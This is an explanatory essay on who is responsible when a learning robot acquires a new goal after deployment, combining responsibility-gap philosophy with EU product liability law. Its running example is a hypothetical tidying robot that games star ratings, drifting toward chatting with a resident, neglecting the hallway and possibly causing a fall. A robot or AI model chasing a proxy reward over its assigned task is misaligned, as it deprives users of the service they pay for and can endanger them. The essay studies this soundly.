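# Robots That Acquire New Goals After Deployment, and Who Is Responsible for the Change

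## What it means for a deployed robot to acquire a new goal

A robot acquires a new goal after deployment when it starts pursuing an outcome that its manufacturer neither built it for nor described to its buyers. This can happen because some robots keep learning while in use, and their software changes in response to what they sense, what they do and how people react to them. The central dispute, which spans robotics, moral philosophy and product law, is over who is responsible for the change. The company that wrote the learning software did not choose the new goal, and the people who live with the robot may not have known they were teaching it.

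### A tidying robot that keeps company

Suppose a household leases a robot to tidy its rooms. Tidying is the robot's designed function, the task for which the manufacturer built, tested and described it. The robot picks things up off the floor, clears tables and puts objects back where they belong. Every so often, a panel on its chest prompts whoever is nearby to rate it from one to five stars, and the software adjusts itself to earn better ratings. One resident, who is home all day, gives more stars when the robot has stayed in the room and talked with her than when it has been off clearing the hallway, though she means nothing in particular by it. By the thirtieth week, the robot spends most of its day beside her chair and tidies in the remaining time. Keeping her company has become its occupation, a sustained activity that takes up a large share of its working time.

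The story can end in two ways. The resident may get up to answer the door, trip over a bag that the robot would have cleared away in its first week, and break her wrist. Or nobody may be hurt, but the rooms stay untidy and the household pays for a service it mostly does not receive, though the resident may well prefer things this way. The robot behaves the same way in both versions, and whatever changed it did so before the resident tripped.

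Several parties contributed to this. The manufacturer, the company that develops the robot or sells it under its own name, decided that the robot should learn from ratings. Another company supplied the general AI model that the robot uses for speech and planning. This arrangement is realistic, since Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides* reports that Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, has been testing OpenAI's GPT-6 on its machines. The leasing company is the operator because it puts the robot to use and decides where and for what it works. The members of the household are its users. They are also its trainers, meaning people whose demonstrations, corrections or ratings the robot learns from after deployment. Someone can have one of these roles without the other. A visiting grandchild who taps five stars for fun is a trainer for that moment, while a resident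 who never touches the panel may only be a user.

### Can a machine do what nobody ordered?

When a robot acquires a new goal, one response is that somebody must have given it that goal, because machines do what they are told. This idea goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her little reason to expect a machine to learn. But the computers he worked with often surprised him, usually because he had calculated too hastily what to expect, and he thought it a fallacy to suppose that whoever grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. He also predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would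 often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) pointed to checkers programs that could outplay their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of playing and training, and concluded that such machines escape the fully effective control of the people who make them. He warned that people might well understand what a machine had done only after it was too late to stop it, so they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

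Star ratings are an imitation of that sort. They stand in for a tidy home, and they stand in for it badly.

### How a robot changes in use

Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react to anything, a question that still confuses discussions of learning machines. He answered that learning changes lesser rules, which hold only temporarily, while the underlying rules stay fixed. He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

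A robot that learns has the same two layers, a policy and a learning procedure underneath it. The policy is the part of the software that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. In most current systems it is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that no engineer writes by hand. The manufacturer writes the learning procedure, which adjusts those numbers, often using a reward, a score for how well things have just gone. Turing had already sketched the principle of building a machine so that a reward signal makes whatever shortly preceded it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes it less likely. He added that these definitions do not assume that the machine has feelings.

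A robot's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. The robot may store a map of the flat, a library of skills, or a note that the resident likes to talk after lunch, and its policy uses this memory to choose actions. The difference matters to anyone investigating what went wrong, because an engineer can read a note and delete it, whereas a learned preference for company may be spread across millions of weights.

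In their survey of robots that improve themselves after deployment, *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) separate two timescales. On a fast loop of milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts while its software stays fixed. On a slow loop of hours to months, accumulated experience changes the software itself. They count a change as "self-evolution" only when it meets three conditions: it comes from the robot's own experience (including human feedback), it lasts, and the robot has some mechanism for starting exploration, reflection or reconfiguration by itself. Post-deployment learning is a wider notion that includes any lasting change in behaviour that comes from the robot's own experience in use, whoever initiates it. The tidying robot easily fits this wider notion. Its shift took place on the slow loop. On any given afternoon it only runs its current policy,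 and somebody who watched it for a week might notice nothing odd.

A robot's goal can change lastingly in three ways. Learning from reward shifts the robot's behaviour towards whatever scores best, whether or not the score reflects what anybody wanted. Adaptation to users happens through the adaptive interface, the part of the robot that adjusts what it offers, says or asks according to how people respond, so the robot and the household gradually develop habits together. In some experimental systems, the software generates its own goals, then trains or plans to reach them.

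### Four histories of the same afternoon

A robot's goal, defined so that an observer could identify it, is an outcome that the robot's behaviour keeps bringing about as circumstances change, by different means where necessary. Suppose the robot follows the resident to the kitchen and, when someone shuts the door, finds another way round or waits until the door opens. Being with her is then one of its goals. If it kept standing by the window where her chair used to be, it would only have a habit tied to a place. This definition leaves open whether the robot understands anything, and philosophers have stricter tests for whether a goal is the robot's own. An acquired goal is one that a robot comes to pursue after deployment and that was not part of its designed function.

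Even so, a robot beside a chair can have got there in quite different ways.

The robot may have found a new means to its old goal. Perhaps the resident leaves fewer cups and newspapers on the floor when the robot sits with her and can take them from her, so sitting with her is a way of tidying. This is an odd method and may not work very well, but if tidying is still the goal, the robot should stop sitting with her once that no longer keeps the floor clear. Buyers want some of this inventiveness. Engineers once had to program robots in painstaking detail or steer them by remote control, but according to the Hindustan Times, people can now give robots goals and leave the robots to pursue them. An unexpected method is therefore weak evidence that a robot has acquired a new goal.

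The resident may instead have asked the robot to sit with her in the afternoons, which gives it a new task by instruction. Keeping her company is still outside the function the robot was designed for, and the lease may or may not permit it, but she clearly chose the task and can withdraw it.

The case above is a third kind, drift towards a proxy reward, which is a measurable score that learning maximises in place of what the designers or users want. In the first weeks the stars roughly tracked the state of the rooms. They also tracked whether the resident was enjoying herself, and conversation earned stars more reliably than a clear hallway did. Each update moved the robot a little further towards conversation, though nobody chose that outcome. Goal drift is the general name for such a gradual move away from the goal a system was given. Its distinguishing feature is that the behaviour follows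 the score, so if the household began to rate only the floor, the robot would probably return to keeping it clear, though this might take weeks.

A robot can also generate a goal itself, without star ratings. Its software proposes "keep the resident company", perhaps because it searches for activities at which the robot can still improve, and the robot then practises it. Nguyen and colleagues place self-generation at the top of their scale of autonomy because the robot creates the experience it learns from, sometimes including tasks and rewards that no engineer specified. They note that each step towards self-generation also removes a human check. Self-generation is still largely confined to the laboratory. Among the self-generation methods they classify, those that produce objectives or training curricula run in simulation, and one such line of work has reached a four-legged robot.

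These histories can overlap. A resident might ask for company once, enjoy it, and give the robot high star ratings, starting a gradual change in its behavior that continues for months after her request. The household sees only a robot next to a chair. Finding out how it came to be there requires the log of instructions, the record of ratings and the history of software updates, which the manufacturer or the operator is far more likely to hold than the household.

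### How far robots on sale learn

Most humanoid robots cannot yet change in this way. Their manufacturers train the control policy in advance for a fixed objective and freeze it at deployment. Nguyen and colleagues consider this the main limitation of the current generation, and they add that most robots discard much of the experience they gather. Of the 32 entries in their classification of methods, only three concern a humanoid whose software updates while it operates, and in all three the data or control that triggers the update comes from outside the robot.

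Learning on real machines works in the laboratory. In one experiment the survey describes, a four-legged robot learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour without a simulator, and then adapted within ten minutes to being pushed. Another system lets a humanoid scan unfamiliar terrain, rebuild it in simulation and retrain its policy in that simulation, all in under ten minutes. In both cases, the robot gets better at something people chose for it, which is still far from a change in what it does all day.

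The market is also young. Over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainment, research or data collection, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in the Hindustan Times. In real-world tests, robots have so far succeeded at only 12% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2026, cited in *Công ty Trung Quốc phát triển hệ thống AI*, a Vietnamese news report from Báo Mới. If a humanoid bought today begins to behave differently, a new software release or a stored preference is a more likely cause than a control policy that has retrained itself at home.

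In October 2026, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, announced a "self-evolving" development system called Unitree Rehearsal. AI agents search the research literature, write control code, and test and train it in simulation. The best results are then checked for use on physical robots, and a separate evaluation system grades the outcome for the next round, with human help where necessary. Xataka considers what Unitree has disclosed closer to a proof of concept than anything else. Wang has said that Unitree's robots could be cleaning rooms as early as 2027, according to TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026), though Báo Mới reports that he called 2028 more realistic. He has since conceded that automated self-improvement is moving more slowly in robotics than in large AI models, according to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why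 robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026).

"Self-evolving" here refers to a system that automates the work of Unitree's engineers. Nothing in the announcement describes a robot that rewrites itself in a customer's home. Home use may still change the robots indirectly. Wang expects more robots in the field to yield more real-world data and so better models, and the Shanghai firm AgiBot also counts on the robots it sells to gather data. Unitree has built roughly 10,000 to 20,000 of its G1 humanoids since May 2024, by Wang's figures in Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X ‘Kung Fu Legend Guardian’*. If what thousands of households reward feeds into the next model, an update could spread their habits to all of their robots. The manufacturer could at least inspect each update before releasing it. It may have no such chance with the robot in the running case, which changes inside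 one flat.

### What "responsible" can mean

A relative who calls the leasing company and demands to know who is responsible may want, among other things, to assign moral blame. Most people think it fair to hold an outcome against someone only if that person could have foreseen it and acted otherwise. The resident gave honest star ratings. The engineer who chose to use star ratings may have been thinking only of a tidy hallway, although one could argue that a competent engineer should have guessed what would happen.

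The relative may instead want an explanation of what changed, when it changed, what data the change was based on, and what the company intends to do about it. People can owe an explanation without having done anything wrong. A school owes parents one after a playground accident, even if every teacher was paying attention.

Legal liability is a duty to pay for harm or otherwise remedy it. It can depend on fault, such as carelessness in design or supervision. It can also be strict, meaning that it does not require proof of fault, so a company may have to pay for a broken wrist even if nobody at the company deserves blame.

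The two endings show that compensation, blame and the duty to explain are separate. After the fall, someone has to pay the medical bills, whatever anyone thinks of the engineer. If the rooms only stay untidy, there is no injury to compensate, a legal dispute would probably be about the leasing fee, and blame seems out of proportion. Yet the household can still reasonably ask why a robot it rented to tidy no longer tidies, and it has the same claim to an answer as it would after an injury. Blame is the hardest of the three to assign because it requires a person who had enough knowledge and control, and a robot that keeps learning after sale leaves everyone involved with less of each.

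## The view that no person can fairly be blamed

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, drew the most radical conclusion from this loss of knowledge and control. For some of what learning machines do, he argued, it would be unfair to blame anybody. The title of his article became the usual name for a situation in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly take the blame for it. His argument has five steps:

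1. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently in the light of them.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use comes to behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict, so neither has enough control over it.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame either of them for what the machine does as a result of its learning.
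4. Giving up such machines is not realistic, because important tasks are too complex and changeable for machines with fixed programs.
5. Society will therefore face more and more harms for which nobody deserves the blame.

The argument also assumes that the machine cannot take the blame itself, which *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* disputes.

The premise about control rests on a test for ordinary machines. An operating manual lists what a device will do in normal use. Someone who follows the manual can foresee the device's behaviour, and Matthias holds that she accepts responsibility for the results by switching it on. If the device does something that is not on the list, she did not control that behaviour, and responsibility returns to the manufacturer. The manual can also be unwritten common knowledge. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because everybody knows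 that candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because candles are not known to explode.

This test does not work for machines that learn, because no list drawn up at the factory stays complete. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run, but it cannot predict what the lift will do on a given afternoon. Matthias thinks that statistics about lifts in general do not settle who is responsible for this one. The delay does not reveal a flaw in construction either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to try things that turn out badly. He also imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO, which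 could learn new movements. The dog discovers that galloping saves battery power, gallops through the flat and injures a child.

The tidying robot has changed more than its gait, and the manual test gives odd results for it. If the manual describes only tidying, it does not cover sitting beside the resident, so responsibility returns to the manufacturer, who can reply that the robot had no defect when it left the factory. If the manual adds that the robot will do more of whatever earns it stars, the robot is behaving as documented and the leasing company is responsible. But nobody at the leasing company could have predicted the afternoons beside the chair from that line, and the test made operators responsible because they were supposed to be able to predict what the robot would do. A manufacturer could also escape responsibility by writing a vaguer manual.

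### Weapons, punishment and the wish for a culprit

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, used similar reasoning about weapons that choose their own targets. In his example, a robot aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. He argued that the programmers are not to blame unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience may make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow also thought it unfair to blame the commanding officer. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, but he thought this comparison fails once the weapon really picks its own targets. He also saw no sense in punishing a machine that cannot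 suffer. Matthias thought learning machines were unavoidable, but Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it.

Sparrow's argument depends on a strong sense of autonomy, in which the machine acts for ends of its own. He grants that the artillery comparison may be close enough if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that people cannot reliably predict what it will do. The tidying robot looks like this weaker case, at least if it is only drifting towards whatever earns it high star ratings. A leasing company that puts the robot in a flat, knowing that it learns, resembles an officer who fires knowing that shells stray. Sparrow's argument therefore does little to excuse the company unless the new goal is in some sense the robot's own.

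In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggested a solution that they thought Sparrow had missed. A person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robot does. A director of the leasing company could sign one too, and the household would then know whom to confront. But it is unclear whether she would deserve the blame if her signature were her only connection to the resident's fall.

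In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) addresses the question of who deserves blame. He thinks lawmakers can close gaps in compensation fairly easily, through strict liability or insurance funds, but he sees no such remedy for what he calls the retribution gap. People who suffer harm look for a culprit, and Danaher cites experiments in which people punish according to how blameworthy they think someone is, even when they claim to care more about deterrence. Robots will cause more harm as they take on more work, but they lack the mental capacities that blame presupposes, and their makers neither intended the harm nor were reckless or grossly negligent about it. No one is then a proper target for punishment. Even if some link to the makers remains, Danaher expects each to bear little blame, because it is spread across a large team in which no individual controlled the finished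 robot. He also worries that people will find a scapegoat.

*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies with a debunking argument, which tries to cast doubt on the retributive intuitions behind Danaher's view by explaining where they come from. Even if the argument succeeds, people would probably still want a culprit, so the danger of scapegoats would remain.

In the running case, Danaher's retribution gap could arise only if the resident breaks her wrist, since hardly anyone wants a person punished for an untidy hallway. Even then, Danaher holds that ordinary negligence is not enough for retributive blame. An engineer who carelessly failed to consider what a lonely person might reward would escape that blame but still be at fault in the everyday sense, so the gap can exist even when many people should have done better.

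### Four things that can go missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that participants in the debate have treated several different problems as one. They distinguish four gaps, which the tidying robot can illustrate.

| Gap | What is missing | In the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for wrongdoing, given what they intended, knew or controlled | Nobody may deserve blame for the resident's fall |
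| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | The leasing company's staff cannot tell the household why the robot stopped tidying |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain and justify their conduct to citizens | This arises only if, say, a city council supplies the robot as part of the resident's care |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they have a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineers watch the ratings, and nobody thinks it is their job to watch how the robot spends its day |

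Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that learning worsens the culpability gap Matthias described, but they deny that learning created it. In large companies and bureaucracies, many people can contribute to a bad outcome without any of them being clearly to blame, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. The running case would have some of this problem even if the robot never learned anything, because the manufacturer, the supplier of the general AI model and the leasing company each control only part of it.

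If nobody gets hurt, the gap in moral accountability is the one that matters most to the household. Sometimes nobody can explain what a neural network did because it is too opaque, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient how a diagnostic system reached its result. But companies also keep technology secret to protect it from competitors and to tie customers to their services. If the manufacturer has a record of the ratings and will not share it, the household goes without an explanation because of the manufacturer's choice rather than the robot's unpredictability.

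### Responsibility without prediction

In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) accept that manufacturers may be unable to predict exactly what a learning robot will do. They examine the best guarantee that learning theory might offer, which comes from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A designer chooses a small error rate ε and a small risk of failure δ. A task is PAC-learnable if a machine using a reasonable amount of computation can, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a rule that is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases.

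Even with such a guarantee in the manual, a buyer would not know how bad the rare errors could be. A robot that is right 99% of the time could still do something disastrous in the remaining 1%. Some tasks that are simple to state provably have no such guarantee. The framework also assumes that the training examples contain no mistakes and come from a fixed probability distribution, and a home is unlikely to meet either condition. The resident's ratings may shift as she gets used to the robot, and the visiting grandchild's star ratings are noise.

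Marino and Tamburrini nevertheless reject Matthias's conclusion, because they deny that responsibility always requires control. Parents can be responsible for damage that their children do, and factory owners for damage that their workers do. Producers are held responsible for damage even more loosely connected to them, under the Latin maxim *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, which means that whoever takes the benefits also takes the burdens. In such cases, people decide which kinds of damage society can tolerate and how to distribute the cost, without first looking for a clear chain of causes. After the fall, a company that profits from the robot could have to pay for the resident's treatment even if nobody had reconstructed the thirty weeks of updates.

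This answers Matthias well on compensation but much less well on blame. He invited a reply about compensation by treating moral and legal responsibility together for most of his article. But Marino and Tamburrini allow that, without control, there may be nobody to hold morally responsible, so a defender of Matthias can accept everything they recommend and still maintain that a responsibility gap remains. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the hope that new liability rules will be enough, because moral and social practices may have to change as well.

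The comparison with parents also helps victims less than it seems to, because Marino and Tamburrini have in mind parents who failed to provide adequate education, care or supervision, which is itself a kind of fault. Anyone who applies the comparison to the manufacturer therefore has to explain what the manufacturer should have done differently.

### Blame for releasing the robot

People ordinarily trace a machine's error back to whoever designed or controlled it. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents Matthias's main insight as the claim that learning undermines this practice. One reply is that the manufacturer can be blamed for an earlier decision, the decision to release the robot. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it hits someone, but he could have decided not to drive. Similarly, a manufacturer may be unable to foresee what its robot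 will turn into, but it knows that it can't and sells the robot anyway.

Danaher considers a sweeping version of the reply, on which it is reckless or grossly negligent to create any highly autonomous machine that could cause harm. He objects that people do not judge the makers of other useful devices this way when somebody misuses them, and that it would be unfair to blame designers for behaviour they could not reasonably have expected. Given Sparrow's point about warnings, a manufacturer that discloses the risk can also say that its customers chose to take it. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual does not properly advertise the dangers, but he regards this as a separate issue and notes that there may have been no safe alternative to sell.

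These defences work well enough against someone who would blame a manufacturer for releasing any learning robot at all, but less well against a complaint about this particular one. The manufacturer let star ratings from whoever happened to be nearby change how the robot spent its entire day. It could have let the robot learn where the cups belong and kept the share of time for tidying fixed. To see the risk, the manufacturer only had to realise that people give good ratings for good company, without foreseeing the resident, her chair or the thirtieth week. This may be easier to say in hindsight, and whether designers can foresee such changes in practice is partly a matter for experiments.

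The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about prediction, which is ambiguous. Matthias writes that a responsible agent must know "the particular facts surrounding his action". If that means foreseeing the particular outcome, he is probably right that nobody could have done so here. But that standard would also excuse someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground, because he does not know which child will pick it up, and we do blame him. If it is enough to foresee the kind of outcome, we cannot conclude that a manufacturer is blameless just because its robot learns. We would have to show that a competent designer could not have expected this kind of change in this robot.

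The premise that society cannot do without learning machines also serves as manufacturers' excuse for releasing them. Matthias mentions planetary exploration, traffic control and automated medical diagnosis, including a system for detecting lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. A leased tidying robot hardly belongs on this list, and most humanoid robots already run on a frozen policy. Marino and Tamburrini do expect that robots will need to learn in homes because homes vary so much, and a robot that could not adapt might tidy badly. That is a good reason to let it learn about the flat, but a much weaker reason to let it learn what to do all day.

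If blame is traced back to the manufacturer's decision, the manufacturer seems to deserve the same blame whether or not the resident later tripped, because the decision was the same. If that blame is mild when the rooms are untidy, it is hard to see how it could become severe because the resident tripped over a bag. Even when tracing identifies someone to blame, the resident's family can still feel that the blame is too small for the injury, much as Danaher predicted.

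### Is anything missing at all?

Some philosophers think the idea of a gap is a mistake. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that a harm caused by such a machine may be blameless, in which case no blame is missing. Otherwise, the blame is indirect and belongs to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. On this view, the resident's fall was an accident if no careful engineer could have expected the robot's drift, but somebody is to blame if a careful engineer would have expected it. Danaher had already conceded that someone who cares only about desert has no complaint when nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He is still concerned about the mismatch between the punishment people want and what anyone deserves.

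For Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, the real problem is that some machines expose people to too much risk. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024) describes this as a control gap, a discrepancy between the causal control that an artificial agent exercises and the moral control that it should possess or emulate. The tidying robot controls whether bags stay on the floor, where somebody might trip over them, but nothing in its software gives that risk its proper weight. The paper proposes four ways to close such gaps: making artificial agents into moral agents, keeping meaningful human control over them, safety engineering and social control. Safety engineering is the most practical for the tidying robot. The manufacturer could require it to clear the hallway first, whatever ratings it gets for conversation.

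Unlike Matthias's argument, this approach gives the manufacturer something to do before anyone gets hurt. It applies less well to the harmless ending, because the household may face no unacceptable risk and still want to know why the robot no longer does its job.

Simpson and Müller, whose position Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept some gaps in culpability. Society accepts that bridges occasionally collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept learning machines on similar terms, as long as engineers keep the failure rate as low as is technologically feasible and reduce the risk both overall and for each person involved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to begging the question, because it is not clear that anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers have for bridges. The running case supports their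 reply. A robot clearly should not drop things on people, but it is not obvious how much of its day a tidying robot may spend on other things.

Peter Königs also grants that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that these need be a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that this position is incoherent, because a responsibility gap, like a calamity, makes no sense if it bothers nobody. This may show only that Königs needs a different word. If the household likes having the robot beside the chair and does not mind the mess, it loses nothing by having no one to blame. If someone breaks a wrist, however, indifference is much harder to defend.

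In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) rejects an assumption he finds among both pessimists and optimists, that technology has opened a responsibility gap which society must either avoid or bridge. Like *Owning Decisions*, his paper divides responsibility into three kinds. Accountability is the practice of responding to misconduct with blame or sanctions, and it normally requires knowledge and control. Attributability concerns whether an action expresses something about the agent. Answerability concerns the reasons someone can give for what they did. Tigard thinks these practices can extend to AI systems, which people can hold to account by imposing sanctions and correcting what the systems have learned.

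An engineer could correct the robot by resetting its learned preferences so that it tidies again. But correcting a machine is not the same as blaming someone, and a relative who wanted an apology would still not have one. Tigard's proposal therefore works better for getting the robot back to tidying than for addressing the complaint Matthias began with.

Recent work examines what people are looking for when they say that responsibility is missing. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two others, one about knowledge and one about misaligned control. *Responsibility gaps and technology* connects the dispute to a much older one about reactive attitudes, which are responses to other people's conduct such as resentment and gratitude. Someone who thinks that being responsible means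 being a fitting target of resentment will see a gap wherever resentment has no target, while someone who gives these attitudes a smaller role can be satisfied with an explanation and a promise to change the software.

*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* treats demands for answers as a way for people to stay connected to what technology does, and *Should Care Robots Answer?* considers how far robots themselves could meet such demands. Kiener (2025), writing in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many agents responsible for the same harm. He means answerability, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. It is easy to find in the running case, where the manufacturer can explain why it let the robot learn from stars, and the leasing company can explain why it did not check on the robot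 for thirty weeks. Both could owe these explanations even if Matthias were right that neither deserves blame. But each knows only part of what happened, so the household could get several honest answers and still not learn why the robot stopped tidying.

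## The view that the manufacturer answers for what it built to learn

A household that gets only partial answers from everyone may prefer the law to name one responsible party in advance. The usual candidate is the manufacturer, because it decided what the robot could learn from and how much learning could change. The moral argument for this choice is that the robot's goals come from the manufacturer's decisions, and the economic argument is that the manufacturer can best prevent accidents and pay for them. The European Union has put much of this view into law, though the law offers more help to someone the robot injures than to someone whose flat it leaves untidy.

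### Whose decisions a learned goal comes from

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, argues that robots are servants that people own, and that people are always responsible for them. In her account, people determine a robot's goals directly, or indirectly by specifying its intelligence, or more indirectly still by specifying how it acquires that intelligence. A manufacturer that lets star ratings adjust a robot's behaviour is specifying how the robot acquires its intelligence. On Bryson's view, people therefore determined that the robot would keep the resident company, even if nobody intended it.

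Bryson's "determine" is a strong word for this. Her reason is that no robot would exist without deliberate human decisions to create it, however indirect the route. That is true, but the robot also would not be in this flat without the leasing company's order and the household's signature. Her "we" includes the people who own and operate robots as well as those who design them, and she thinks that damage caused by a tool is ordinarily the operator's fault, unless the tool was poorly made. Her argument is therefore a stronger reason not to blame the robot than to blame the manufacturer in particular.

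A narrower argument singles out the manufacturer. The resident could teach the robot to neglect the hallway only because the manufacturer had let ratings change how the robot spent its day, so the manufacturer can hardly blame the resident for the neglect.

Bryson also gives an example that fits the harmless ending. A train misses its scheduled stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, and nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. The company has saved a salary and lowered the standard of service it takes responsibility for. A household whose robot has stopped tidying is in much the same position as the stranded passenger.

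The legal scholar Bertolini, in *Robots as Products*, also holds the manufacturer responsible, but for a different reason. He argues that robots are products, and that ordinary product liability should apply to them, as long as they lack self-awareness and free will. He does not think the ability to learn changes this. Much learning can take place before sale, just as a guide dog finishes its training before it starts work. If a robot can still modify itself afterwards, the producer chose to give it that capacity and should have done so only with adequate safeguards.

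Bertolini applies this to Matthias's lift, which left an executive stranded on the 34th floor, and finds the case straightforward. Any designer could foresee that traffic in an office building varies, so the producer should have designed the learning program to detect unusual days, such as the day of a conference, and not rely on them too heavily. The producer should also have included a way to override the program in an emergency. Bertolini would hold the producer liable for both omissions.

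But the lift never took on a different task. In an earlier passage, Bertolini says that "different considerations" should apply to a robot that modifies itself to perform tasks other than those for which it was conceived, which fairly describes the tidying robot. He later comes close to withdrawing this exception, arguing that even a robot that modifies itself after release is using a capacity its creator gave it. That argument is convincing where the manufacturer's own reward produced the change, but it would be less convincing if the household had installed somebody else's software.

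### Who can prevent, insure and spread the loss

Wagner (2024) makes the economic case in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, arguing that liability should follow control over risk, and that digital technology moves control from users to manufacturers. In a self-driving car, the driver becomes a passenger, and the company that designed the software decides how the car behaves. If other people pay for the accidents, the company has too little reason to choose a safer design. A manufacturer that never pays for a fall might not bother to make the tidying robot clear the hallway first, since the change would take some engineering time and might lose the robot a few stars.

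Wagner traces an older argument to Roger Traynor, a judge on the California Supreme Court, who argued in a 1944 case about Coca-Cola that an injury is a heavy burden for one consumer, whereas the manufacturer can insure against it and add the premium to the price. Suppose a company has 50,000 robots in homes and they cause ten falls a year, at €20,000 each. The falls cost €200,000 a year, which is only €4 per robot, but a resident who had to pay for one fall might lose a year's savings.

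Sometimes only one of the two arguments applies. Bertolini points out that making a producer pay when it was not negligent gives it no further incentive to improve safety and only raises the price, because the producer has to buy more insurance. If a robot drifts in a way that testing could not have revealed, only the argument from spreading the loss remains, and a common fund might spread it just as well. Both arguments support holding the tidying robot's manufacturer responsible, because it had a cheap precaution available.

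In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability aimed mainly at the operators of AI systems. After some internal controversy, the European Commission chose to update the rules on manufacturers instead, and Wagner thinks it chose correctly.

### The European rules and their start date

The result was the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a product liability directive from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, but the old rules continue only for products supplied before that day, so neither directive would have covered a robot first supplied on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on 7 May, changed the date to 8 December to close the gap. The 1985 rules still apply to a robot that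 reached the market this autumn, so the tidying robot in this example arrives in 2027.

Liability under the Directive is strict, so the resident has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The lease cannot take away her right to compensation, because Article 15 forbids contract terms that limit or exclude liability towards an injured person.

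The resident would normally claim against the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is based outside the Union, as Unitree is, she can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the Union, if it has one. The supplier of the general AI model may also be liable if the model was defective, but it has a defence if the defect came from the design of the robot around it. That defence may apply here because the star ratings were the robot maker's idea. The leasing company is probably a distributor, which would be liable under these rules only if no liable company in the Union could be identified and it failed to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the resident's request. If it leases the robot under its own brand, it counts as a manufacturer.

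### Is a robot that stops tidying unsafe?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release (Article 7(2)(c)), which the 1985 rules did not mention.

The lawmakers explained this addition in recital 32 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The directive's 64 opening recitals help courts interpret its articles but cannot override them. According to recital 32, people may legitimately expect manufacturers to design software and its underlying algorithms so as to prevent hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should therefore remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This is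 almost a direct reply to Matthias, who saw the unpredictability of learning as a reason to excuse the manufacturer.

Recital 31 also rules out a defense that his manual test allowed. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The manufacturer could therefore still be liable even if the manual said that the robot would do more of whatever earns it stars.

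Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, notes that the Directive contains little on this subject beyond Article 7(2)(c) and recital 32. He would apply the provision only to systems that keep changing after release. He calls these systems "generative AI", a term most people use for systems that produce text or images. On his reading, the provision would clearly cover the tidying robot but not a humanoid with a frozen policy.

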